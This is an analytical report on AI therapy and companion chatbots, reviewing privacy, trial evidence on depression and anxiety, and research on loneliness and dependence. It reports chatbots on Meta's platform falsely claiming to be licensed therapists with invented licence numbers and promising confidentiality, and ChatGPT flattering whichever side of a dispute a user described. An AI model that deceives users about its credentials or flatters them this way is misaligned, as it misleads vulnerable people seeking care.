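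Lawmakers could fix much of this privacy problem by extending medical confidentiality to chatbots. Careful developers can also do a good deal to protect users' privacy without a new law. Heinz told Valley News that Dartmouth keeps Therabot on servers it controls, follows the standards of the US health privacy law, lets only approved researchers see conversations and has never used those conversations for training. He added that removing names does not make such records anonymous, because details of a person's life can still identify them.

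A stronger solution would be a model that runs entirely on the user's device, so that no company receives the conversation. That would offer about as much privacy as a self-help book, but nobody could supervise it or notice an emergency. Therapists deal with the same conflict between privacy and safety by keeping conversations confidential except when someone is in serious danger, and a supervised chatbot would need a similar rule.

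### Invented credentials

For 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, a reporter spent weeks in 2025 talking to therapist characters that users had created in Meta's AI Studio. When the reporter told one that they were severely depressed and asked if it was licensed, it falsely claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and more than ten years' experience, gave a fake licence number, and promised that everything they discussed was "completely confidential".

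A language model makes this kind of mistake easily, because if its instructions describe a therapist, the most likely answer to a question about qualifications is one a therapist would give. Telling the model not to claim qualifications may not be enough. The Consumer Federation of America built a character on Meta's platform and instructed it not to say it was licensed. The character still claimed to have a licence in North Carolina and made up a licence number, according to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*.

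The Federation led a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about Meta and Character.AI. It noted that both companies' own terms forbid characters that give professional advice, and that the promises of confidentiality contradict their privacy policies. Meta meanwhile added a scripted reply saying that the characters are not licensed. Even characters unrelated to therapy gave this reply when someone mentioned a "licensed therapist". In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI, alleging the unlawful practice of medicine (Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026)). The law it relies on does not require proof of injury.

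False credentials are a serious objection to the products that claim them, but hardly to therapy chatbots in general. When someone asks Therabot whether it is a real therapist, for example, it replies that it is an AI agent trained by Dartmouth researchers. A self-help author with a fake doctorate would be just as dishonest, but that would not be an argument against self-help books. Turkle, however, thinks that even an honest label doesn't solve the problem. She argues that if a chatbot calls itself "I", remembers the user's sister and expresses concern, the user will come to treat it as a person despite the disclaimer.

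### Therapy as a relationship between people

Turkle sets out her position in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of experts' answers to questions about the subject. She accepts that people report feeling better after talking to machines, but argues that this isn't necessarily the goal of therapy. A human therapist, she says, tries to develop the patient's capacity for relationships, empathy and resilience, even if the patient doesn't leave a session happier or less lonely. A trial that measures only symptoms would not show whether a chatbot had developed these capacities.

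Many therapists agree with her. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* analyses comments from mental health professionals in several countries, and the most common theme was that AI cannot replicate the relationship at the core of therapy. Some who practise psychoanalytic methods cited transference, in which a patient brings feelings about other important people into the relationship with the therapist. Therapists know more about this than most people, but they also have an interest in protecting their jobs.

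Turkle's case contains several arguments, which stand up to testing differently.

### Vulnerability on both sides

People often find a chatbot easier to confide in because nobody is there to judge them. Turkle thinks this ease is the problem, since "intimacy without vulnerability is not intimacy at all". A patient who tells a therapist something shameful risks seeing the therapist recoil, and learns something important when that doesn't happen. Therapists are vulnerable too, though less so, because patients can upset them and they have also been ill, lost people and been afraid. A chatbot has no body and nothing at stake. Moore and colleagues similarly argue that a client cannot fully practise human relationships with something that is not human.

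Improving the models would not resolve this objection, because it doesn't depend on the chatbot doing anything badly. Confiding in a chatbot does seem different from practising trust in another person, but it is less clear how far treatment depends on that practice. Someone with a fear of spiders mainly needs to spend time near spiders, while someone who has never trusted anybody may need the practice Turkle describes.

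Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded Woebot, gives the proponents' reply in the same collection. She regards the bond with a therapy chatbot as a means to an end, because people who feel understood are more willing to do the difficult exercises that help them change. She contrasts this with companion chatbots, where the relationship is the product. Darcy has an obvious stake in therapy chatbots, but her account fits CBT fairly well.

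Self-help books are a problem for the strongest version of Turkle's claim. If nobody could recover without a relationship, these books would never work. Her defenders could answer that books may relieve symptoms but are not therapy. That makes the claim more plausible, but the claim then gives no reason to stop people from using a chatbot as they would a book. Moore and colleagues also note that conversations with non-human partners may help some autistic people learn how to interact with others.

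### Being cared about

In *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube comments on AI and therapy, one commenter wrote that her therapist's horror at what had happened to her in childhood "really started helping me heal". Seeing her therapist moved by her in particular, she learned something about her own worth that she might not have learned from a chatbot writing, correctly, that no child should go through such a thing.

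Turkle calls a chatbot's empathy "pretend empathy" and describes the conversation as "one-on-none" instead of one-on-one. Like Weizenbaum, she objects that a program has not lived a human life, so her objection would apply even to a future AI with feelings of some kind.

The difficulty for Turkle's argument is that patients cannot see directly whether anyone cares about them. Therabot's users rated their working alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Darcy mentions that the usual questionnaire asks people whether they feel the chatbot cares about them. On Turkle's view, those who say yes are mistaken. But if feeling cared about is what helps, the mistake might help them, at least until they notice it.

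People seem to care about who is answering as well as what the answer says. Bertina and Shakeri describe an experiment with 50 personal dilemmas from newspaper advice columns. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more empathetic and helpful than the columnists', but preferred to consult a human about their own problems. A useful trial would give one group of patients replies from a therapist and another group replies of the same quality from a chatbot, with all patients knowing which they had. Any difference in how the groups fared would suggest how much the human presence adds.

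A crisis text line passes Turkle's test even if the volunteer is tired and clumsy, because someone is there and wants the texter to live. A mediocre therapist who spends the hour distracted is a harder case. The therapist has lived a human life but isn't listening, and it is difficult to see why the patient is better off than with a machine that seems attentive. Turkle could say that this therapist has failed at something a machine cannot even attempt, but that may be little comfort to patients who can afford only that therapist.

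### Discomfort and challenge

Therapists often have to tell clients things they don't want to hear. In *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the therapist Cohen argues that chatbots are too agreeable to do this, and that clients who get used to constant validation become less able to cope with disagreement. She uses chatbots alongside therapy, for example to help clients organise their thoughts before a session.

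Strad, a technology worker, described in a forum post how he used ChatGPT during an argument with his partner. ChatGPT praised his emotional maturity and found weaknesses in her position. When he started a new chat and described the argument from her side, it praised her maturity and found weaknesses in his position. A therapist might have asked what he was leaving out of his account.

Cohen goes too far in describing the ability to challenge harmful thoughts as uniquely human. The APA itself advises people to ask a chatbot to challenge their thinking, and developers can train models to do so unprompted. Excessive agreement is a fault in how companies have built current systems, but it matters because the people who most need to be challenged are often the least likely to ask for it. Some therapists also avoid difficult subjects, and a self-help book cannot detect when a reader skips a difficult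 chapter.

A better version of the argument applies even to a chatbot without this fault. In *The hard problem of AI therapy*, the psychotherapist Josh Lipson imagines an AI therapist as perceptive as the best humans that never flatters. He thinks it would still cause trouble because it is always available. Between weekly therapy sessions, patients have days to try out what they have learned. An anxious person with a chatbot might instead ask whether they handled an email badly, feel relieved, and ten minutes later ask whether the recipient is angry. Each reassurance makes the next moment of doubt harder to bear alone. Candido has a similar worry, so his patients can reach him in an emergency but not to ask a question.

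Chatbots don't have to offer unlimited access, though. A developer could limit a chatbot to one session a week, or have it decline to discuss the same email again and explain why. Lipson replies that companies have no incentive to offer less and that users would not pay more for it. This may well be true of consumer apps, but a health service could impose limits if they improved results.

His argument also has to account for the benefits of constant access. Crisis lines are open all night for good reason, and Wright's main example of a useful chatbot is one that reminds someone of their calming techniques when a panic attack begins at two in the morning. The same chatbot might help that person but feed another person's habit of seeking reassurance. It would need to tell the two people apart, which again requires clinical judgement.

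### The facts in dispute

The philosophical disagreement about whether a machine can give therapy may never end, but people on all sides also make different assumptions about four matters of fact:

- How well chatbots relieve symptoms. Beating no help is enough for people who have no therapist, but not for replacing a therapist who is available. Supporters of supervised tools think that purpose-built chatbots may help some patients, and that their results say little about ChatGPT. Turkle accepts that people may feel better, but does not regard it as enough.
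- What happens to people over years of use. Zuckerberg expects companions to add to people's relationships. Turkle and Lipson fear that users will find human relationships harder to tolerate. If long-term users turned out to have closer friendships than similar people who did not use companions, one of the main practical arguments for human therapy only would lose much of its force.
- How often chatbots cause serious harm. Diel, Torous and colleagues' review of 119 papers listed 22 types of harm, but found that it was unclear how often faults such as sycophancy occur and how much they affect users, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). Without a rate, nobody can tell whether the benefits are larger.
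- Whether anyone can show that a chatbot is safe before it treats people unsupervised. Proponents of wide access hope that better models and more testing will be enough. Heinz is more cautious because "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back", so a test can cover only a small part of what might happen.

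## Do chatbots relieve symptoms as well as a human therapist?

For someone with no therapist, a chatbot only has to be better than nothing. A company that sells a therapy chatbot has to show that its product works better than ChatGPT, which its customers can already use. A health service that wants to replace its therapists needs a chatbot that is about as good as they are.

Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot is as good as a qualified therapist. Trials suggest that chatbots relieve depression a little compared with no treatment, at least for a few weeks. The evidence on anxiety is weaker. A small trial found no clear difference between a therapy chatbot and ChatGPT.

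### Therabot against a waitlist

In the Therabot trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Heinz and his colleagues recruited 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest were on a waitlist. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waitlist, a large effect size (above 0.8). Anxiety also fell more in the Therabot group.

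Without a control group, the full 6.1-point improvement would have been attributed to Therabot. Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash, ran a pilot with 299 adults and no control group, and people from the company co-wrote the paper. Such a pilot can show whether people are willing to use a chatbot, but it is very weak evidence that the chatbot improved their symptoms.

Staff also monitored Therabot, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*). The large effect therefore came from Therabot with human supervision, and nobody knows how well its users would have done without that supervision.

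### What the pooled trials found

In a meta-analysis, Sohn and colleagues averaged the results of 38 trials with 7,401 participants, giving more weight to the more precise trials, and found an effect size of 0.31 for depression. If PHQ-9 scores have a spread of about six points, this is an advantage of a little under two points, roughly half of Therabot's. For anxiety, the average effect size across 34 trials was 0.28.

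Other reviews asked narrower questions. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covered 29 trials of CBT chatbots, all in adults with at least mild symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also looked at CBT but included only ten trials. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) separated scripted chatbots from ones based on language models.

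In the table, a positive number favours the chatbot. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval, the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes zero, the chatbots may have had no effect on average.

| Review | Chatbots | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | Any | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Gong and colleagues | CBT | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
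| Yuan and colleagues | CBT | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Du and colleagues | Scripted | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Du and colleagues | Language model | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 trials in their review, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, and found an average effect of 0.46 on depression, higher than Sohn's figure. But the interval runs from −0.10 to 1.02, so they could not rule out that the chatbots had no effect.

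### Why the averages differ

The reviewers pooled different trials. Sohn's team included any chatbot trial that measured depression or anxiety, even if the chatbot was meant for something else. One chatbot taught young women about fertility, and another helped people with Parkinson's disease practise smiling and speaking. Fifteen of their 39 trials involved people with no particular mental health problem.

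Those people had few symptoms to begin with. In Sohn's review, the effect on depression was 0.07 in such groups, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.64 in clinical groups. Sohn's team warn that this pattern may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to average the next time. But this should happen just as much in the control groups, so it is hard to see how it could create a difference between them and the chatbot groups. It seems more likely that a chatbot cannot do much to improve the mood of someone who already feels fine.

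Gong's team left out people without symptoms, which probably helps explain their higher figure for depression. They criticise an earlier review for including a trial of health workers in Malawi and another of American women who had recently given birth. Yuan and colleagues included both trials, and the Malawi trial, which had an effect of only 0.07, supplied 487 of their 1,301 participants.

Yuan's team classed the new mothers as a clinical group, though Sohn's team classed them as non-clinical. This may partly explain why Yuan's team found no significant difference between clinical and healthier groups.

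In Yuan's review, chatbots had a larger effect when compared with self-help books (0.53) than with waitlists (0.19), even though a good book should be harder to beat. This doesn't show that reading a self-help book is worse than waiting, because the participants' ages may explain the difference. In four of the five book trials, the average age was under 27, and Yuan's team found larger effects in younger people generally. Ten trials are too few to separate the effect of age from the effect of having a book to read.

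The disagreement over anxiety may have more to do with the treatment. CBT for anxiety usually includes exposure, in which patients gradually face what they fear. A man who dreads speaking in meetings might first ask one question, then give a short update, and find each time that nobody laughs. Only one of Yuan's ten chatbots used exposure. The others mostly helped people examine their thoughts and do more of what they enjoy, which suits depression better. Yuan's team think chatbot makers may avoid exposure because a chatbot has trouble judging how frightened someone is, and badly timed exposure can make anxiety worse.

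The first trial of Woebot compared students who used the chatbot for two weeks with a group who only received information, not with people seeing a human therapist. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, with an effect size of about 0.44, but the groups did not differ on anxiety (*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*).

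### How far to trust the averages

Sohn's team judged 35 of their 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, meaning that the way researchers ran them could have distorted the results. Usually, participants knew whether they had a chatbot and also rated their own symptoms. Someone using a promising new treatment may look for signs of progress, while someone still waiting for it may be disappointed. Either reaction could change whether a person answers "several days" or "more than half the days", even if both people feel the same.

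This would tend to exaggerate the benefit but probably does not explain all of it. In Gong and colleagues' review, the four trials at low risk of bias had the largest average effect on depression, at 0.78. If the benefit came only from poor methods, we would expect these trials to show a smaller effect than the others, though four trials are too few to settle the matter.

Unpublished trials are another concern, because companies and researchers may not write up disappointing results. Sohn's team and Yuan's team both found signs of this for depression, as did *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in adolescents and young adults. Gong's team found no such signs.

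Dropout causes a similar problem. On average, 22% of participants dropped out of the trials in Gong's review, and 16 of the 29 research teams analysed only those who finished. If people leave because a chatbot isn't helping, counting only those who stay makes it look more effective. Completion rates for the chatbots' programmes ranged from 2.8% to 94%, so a result from a trial with weekly reminders may not apply to an app that people download and soon stop using.

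Chatbots seem to help with depression on average, but even if that average is accurate, a particular chatbot may not help. Statisticians describe this variation with a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably fall. In Yuan's main analysis it runs from a benefit of 1.09 to a harm of 0.30, and in Gong's from a benefit of 1.23 to a harm of 0.13.

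After Gong's team removed five trials whose results were out of line with the rest, the interval no longer included zero. This is not very convincing, because removing inconsistent results always makes the remaining ones look more consistent. It also raised the average benefit from 0.55 to 0.65.

Both teams rated the certainty of their evidence as low, and Gong's team rated it very low for the longer-term effect on anxiety.

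### Whether the benefit lasts

Most of the trials ended within two months. Only 11 of the 29 research teams in Gong's review checked on participants again after treatment, usually one to three months later. At that follow-up, the average effect on depression was 0.32, down from 0.55 at the end of treatment. The effect on anxiety was 0.19, with an interval that included zero.

These figures come from different sets of trials, so they don't show exactly how much the benefit shrank. But depression often returns, and a few weeks of relief is worth much less than lasting recovery. Short-term relief may be all that someone on a three-week waiting list needs from a chatbot, but it would not be enough for someone who has been told that the chatbot is their treatment.

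### Old chatbots, new conclusions

Most of this research concerns chatbots that pick their replies from a prepared set. Sohn's team counted 31 trials of this type and only eight of chatbots that generate text. Yuan's team included eight and two in their review, and found no new eligible trials when they searched again in August 2026.

Some of these labels are doubtful. Sohn's team list a Chinese chatbot called XiaoNan as generative and another, XiaoE, as choosing from prepared replies, while Yuan's team label them the other way round. The generative group also includes some systems released before ChatGPT, so even that group is a poor guide to current products.

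Du and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of language-model chatbots separately, but their intervals were so wide that they are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or considerable harm. Yining Hua and colleagues also found little evidence on this question in a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry*. Only 16% of the studies of language-model chatbots had tested whether they improved patients' symptoms. Most were at earlier stages, such as checking the quality of replies.

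The averages above are therefore not evidence that confiding in ChatGPT relieves depression. A newer chatbot may well do better than Woebot because it can interpret more of what people write, but so far Gong's team has found almost no difference in the effect on depression between scripted chatbots (0.59) and those that used some form of AI (0.52).

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, divided 147 English-speaking adults into three groups. One group used ChatMind, a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which spends little time on the causes of a problem and helps the person find a small step that would improve things. Another group talked to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. Participants in both groups were supposed to have nine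 conversations in three weeks. The third group only filled in questionnaires.

Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with questionnaires alone (effect size 0.47), and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (0.44). Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire that also measures how much depression interferes with daily life. According to the researchers, a change on the PHQ-9 usually has to be about 3.3 points to matter to patients. The average benefit was smaller than that, though some people presumably gained more.

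The gap between the chatbots was only 0.2 points, but the confidence interval runs from ChatMind being 2.6 points better to 2.2 points worse. A difference of either size would be about as large as the whole benefit of using a chatbot. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect only a very large effect. Many participants also dropped out, though the paper is inconsistent about how many. One set of figures implies 37% and another 52%.

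Only 39% of ChatMind's users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind was harder to access, because people needed a promotional code, and its fixed format may have bored them. Low completion limits how much a therapy chatbot can help, even if its exercises are good.

If a larger trial confirmed that ChatGPT relieves symptoms as well as therapy chatbots do, therapy chatbots would lose one of their main selling points. They could still be worth having if they were safer. ChatMind was set up to detect language about self-harm and refer the user to a helpline, while the researchers relied on ChatGPT's built-in protections. The trial had 147 participants who were not in psychiatric treatment, so it cannot show which approach is safer.

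The improvement may also have had little to do with either chatbot's replies. Participants in both chatbot groups regularly set aside at least ten minutes to describe their troubles, and the control group did not. A fourth group that spent the same time writing in a diary would have shown whether the replies mattered.

### What would count as being as good as a therapist

Comparing effect sizes from separate trials can mislead, because an effect size depends on the control group and the patients as well as the treatment. Kuta and colleagues point out that their effect sizes are in the range usually reported for psychotherapy, 0.11 to 0.61. However, their volunteers were not seeking treatment, and their control group did nothing. A therapist would find it much harder to achieve the same effect size with patients who have been depressed for years, in a trial where the control group sees a family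 doctor.

A chatbot's session can score well for empathy on a scale made for human therapists, as in the study mentioned earlier, and still leave the patient no better. Patients' ratings of their bond with Therabot also don't show whether their symptoms improved.

To call a chatbot comparable to a therapist, one would want a trial with these features:

- **A direct comparison.** Researchers assign patients at random to the chatbot or to qualified therapists who deliver a treatment that is known to work.
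- **Proof that the therapists helped.** In the same trial, their patients do better than people who have no therapist. If they don't, a chatbot could match the therapists by being equally useless.
- **A limit set in advance.** The researchers decide how much worse the chatbot could be and still be acceptable, and the result rules out anything worse than that.
- **Realistic patients and enough time.** The participants resemble the people therapists actually treat, and the researchers follow them for months and record harm in both groups.

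Few researchers have directly compared chatbots with human therapists. In *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026) examined 14 earlier reviews and concluded that the evidence on symptoms was still inconclusive, partly because comparisons with traditional therapy were lacking. In one of those reviews, only one of 13 studies used traditional therapy as the comparison.

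### Students who pretended to be a chatbot

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 90 young adults in China with mild to severe anxiety. A third had CBT sessions with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a third had them with a human, and a third had no treatment. The sessions took place by text for an hour, twice a week, over four weeks.

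The human counsellors were ten undergraduates with three months of training and an experienced supervisor. They pretended to be AI, so everyone who had sessions believed the counsellor was a machine. This separated the effect of what a human writes from the comfort of knowing that a human wrote it.

Scores on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire fell by 1.9 points with the chatbot and 3.6 points with the students. In the main analysis, neither group did significantly better than the untreated group. The students' group did significantly better only when the analysis left out the three participants who had quit, so that result is not firm.

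The students' clients did, however, rate their sessions as more beneficial, giving them an average of 64 on a scale from 15 to 75, compared with 54 for the chatbot. In interviews, people who had talked to the chatbot described it as formulaic and some of its suggestions as impractical. The chatbot group also stopped improving after two weeks. Both groups thought they were talking to AI, so prejudice against machines cannot explain the gap, and the students apparently wrote more helpful messages.

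The trial's chatbot used GPT-3.5, a very old model, and a current one would probably be less formulaic. Undergraduates rather than qualified therapists wrote the human replies, and some of these sounded mechanical because the students had to imitate a machine. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how today's chatbots compare with professionals, and its main result gives no good reason to think that either treatment worked.

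### AI feedback in an online course

A Swedish trial had more patients and used newer models. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) gave adults with social anxiety a nine-week online course. Participants read a module each week, did exercises such as facing a feared social situation, and sent in their homework. About once a week, some received written feedback from a human and others received it from an OpenAI model.

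The human feedback came from three licensed psychologists and ten psychology students in their last term of clinical training. A licensed psychologist read every AI feedback message before it was sent and could change it, but never did. This suggests that the messages were good enough to send, but it does not show that they were as good as a therapist's best work, because a busy reviewer may approve a message that is merely acceptable.

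Both groups started at about 40 on a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. Among those who filled it in at the end, the average was 28 with AI feedback and 24 with human feedback, but nearly half of each group did not fill it in. In the main analysis, which also used the weekly scores of people who later dropped out, the advantage of human feedback was only 1.15 points and was not statistically significant.

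### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

A difference is statistically significant when the data would be surprising if the two treatments worked equally well. With few participants, even a large difference may not be surprising enough. If someone compared a good therapist with a useless one using five patients each, they would probably find no significant difference, because the trial would be too small to detect the real one.

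Researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that one treatment is not meaningfully worse than another. They choose a margin, the largest disadvantage they would accept, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything larger. The Swedish team chose a margin of 3.32 points. Their confidence interval ran from the AI feedback being 3.62 points better to it being 5.91 points worse. The AI feedback failed the test because it might have been worse by more than the margin.

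Failing this test does not show that AI feedback is worse. The source of the feedback most likely made little difference. The team calculated a probability of about 79% that the true difference was within the margin in either direction, 17% that AI feedback was meaningfully worse for patients and 4% that it was meaningfully better.

The trial was too small to give a precise enough estimate. The team had planned for 480 participants but stopped at 263, of whom 176 were in the groups that received feedback. The interval extends about 4.8 points either side of the estimate. To pass with the same estimate, it could extend only about 2.2 points (3.32 − 1.15). Because precision grows with the square root of the number of people, making the interval 2.2 times narrower would take nearly five times as many, or about 850 people receiving feedback. Even the planned 480 would not have been enough unless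 the estimate had also moved in the AI's favour.

The team say they set the margin in advance, but they registered the trial publicly only in April 2026, the month recruitment ended. Outsiders therefore have less assurance than usual that nobody changed the plan during the trial.

### Feedback that may not have mattered

Hlynsson's team also gave 44 people the same course without feedback. Those who answered the final questionnaire averaged 24 points, slightly better than the average of 26 among those who had feedback. On average, people who took the course, with or without feedback, did far better than people on a waitlist, with an effect size of 1.23.

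The course itself seems to have produced most of the improvement. The trial did not show that a therapist's feedback made a difference, so matching that feedback is not evidence that AI can do a therapist's job. The researchers warn that the comparison with the group that got no feedback is uncertain, because only 20 of its 44 members gave final scores, and other research suggests that human guidance helps somewhat.

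The AI also took on only a small task, writing feedback, which takes a therapist about 20 minutes per patient each week. It did not assess anyone, choose the treatment or hold a conversation, and a psychologist still had to read what it wrote. This is good evidence for letting AI draft feedback in a supervised course, which the American Psychological Association and Heinz might accept, but it does little to support replacing therapists with an app.

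The trial's use of deception is its most interesting part for supporters of human-only therapy. The team misled half of the participants who received feedback about whether a human or AI had written it, after they had consented to possible deception. Before the course, 74% of people rated human feedback as more credible. Yet those who were told a human was writing to them improved no more than those who were told it was AI, and felt no stronger alliance.

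Turkle would expect it to matter whether people believe a person is there. This result is only slight evidence against her view, partly because the deception did not work very well. When participants rated the source at the end, from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), those who were told it was human gave an average of only 47, so many of them suspected a machine. Weekly comments on homework are also very different from the relationship she has in mind.

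### Who the trials left out

Researchers kept many of the most vulnerable people out of these trials. Hlynsson's team excluded anyone with a significant risk of suicide, a suicide attempt in the previous three months or severe depression. The Chinese team excluded people who had recently had a major depressive episode or attempted suicide, and anyone ever diagnosed with a mental illness. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress. Du and colleagues excluded people with psychosis, bipolar disorder or a risk of suicide from their review.

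Screening out suicidal people was sensible, since it would be hard to justify giving them an untested chatbot or putting them on a waitlist. But results from people who passed such a screening apply only to similar people. Anyone can download a chatbot from an app store without being asked about suicide, and ChatGPT is also open to anyone.

Even with screening, a chatbot intended for people with mild depression will also be used by some who are in danger. The Swedish trial excluded people at high risk of suicide, but by the end 11 participants, about 10% of those who answered the question, reported suicidal thoughts. The team attributed no serious harm to the treatment. Staff in the Therabot trial also had to respond to suicidal thoughts among participants.

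In Sohn's review, 23 of the 39 trials reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events. Even careful monitoring of a few hundred people would probably miss a rare but severe harm.

On this evidence, a health service could reasonably offer a tested chatbot to adults with mild or moderate depression who are waiting for therapy or would otherwise have no treatment, after checking that they are not at high risk. It would need therapists to do the checking and to take over when someone got worse. It could not cite any of these trials as a reason to withdraw a therapist from a suicidal patient, because the researchers deliberately avoided testing that.

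## What long-term companionship does to loneliness and dependence

Most of the symptom trials ended within two months, but companies design companion chatbots for years of use. Over that time a companion might ease someone's loneliness, or it might take the place of their friends until they feel they can't manage without it.

Loneliness is the gap between the social contact people want and the contact they have, so someone with a busy social life can still be lonely. Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling that one needs it and becoming distressed when separated from it.

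Talking to an AI companion makes people less lonely for a while, but there is little evidence of a lasting benefit. Over a year, heavier users tend to do slightly worse, though nobody has yet shown that the companions cause this.

### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a loneliness scale of 0 to 100, scores fell by about seven points among people who talked to either the chatbot or the stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The experiment showed that the chatbot helped, but with only about 50 people in each conversation group, it could not show that a chatbot is as good as a stranger.

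In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Users' average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it, a small effect (0.20). The relief seems to have worn off by the next day, since users were about as lonely before their chats as the control group, which averaged between 33 and 37 on days two, three and five. The gap between the groups did not grow over the week.

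The researchers also compared three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a warm companion and 2.1 points with a businesslike assistant. It did not change with a chatbot that only helped with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, so this is good evidence that a warm manner matters.

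The researchers think the companion reduces loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, that is, listened to with attention, empathy and respect. Users of the companion rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100, compared with 25 for users of the assistant. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because people rated how heard and how lonely they felt at the same time, and a good mood could have improved both ratings. Users felt less lonely even though Turkle would call the companion's empathy pretend.

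### An app that sends students to other people

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with 486 students at three American colleges. Some had access to Flourish, a wellness app, for six weeks, and the rest were on a waitlist. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, holds short conversations and then suggests an activity, such as going for a walk or paying someone a compliment.

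Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students with the app, whose sense of belonging also rose a little. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

Six of the twelve main outcomes improved significantly, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the improvements were very small, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing twelve outcomes. The students also knew whether they had the app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes it, and a third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it.

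The researchers suspect that the app helped partly by getting students to do things with other people, so the benefit, if it is real, may not come from the chatbot's company. That would be a good reason to build companions that encourage users to spend time with others, but it would not support companions that simply keep users talking.

### A month with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They report that participants became slightly less lonely on average, but also spent slightly less time socialising. There was no comparison group without the chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

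People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely, dependent and sociable they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

The researchers did randomly assign the topic and whether people typed or spoke. People who discussed a set personal question each day ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but also slightly less dependent. This counts against the simple idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it. People who spoke to ChatGPT did better than those who typed, but the advantage faded among heavier users. Random assignment makes these comparisons more reliable than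 the one between heavy and light users, but they could still be biased because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the type of chatbot affected.

The study also provides little evidence about intense attachments. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28. After the first week, average dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

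### A chatbot against a fellow student

Every day for two weeks, 296 first-term students at the University of British Columbia took part in a study of loneliness. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student, some talked to an AI "friend" designed to be supportive, and others wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely, and that the chatbot worked no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted each other.

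In a later paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) points out that the paired students had briefly met in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A better chatbot might therefore have done better. But the in-person meeting also shows what a person can offer that a chatbot cannot, since a fellow student may become a friend and introduce you to others.

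First-year students are also unusually easy to match with someone, because they live among hundreds of people looking for friends. An 80-year-old who cannot leave the house may have nobody to text, so this trial is weak evidence about what a companion would do for them.

### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

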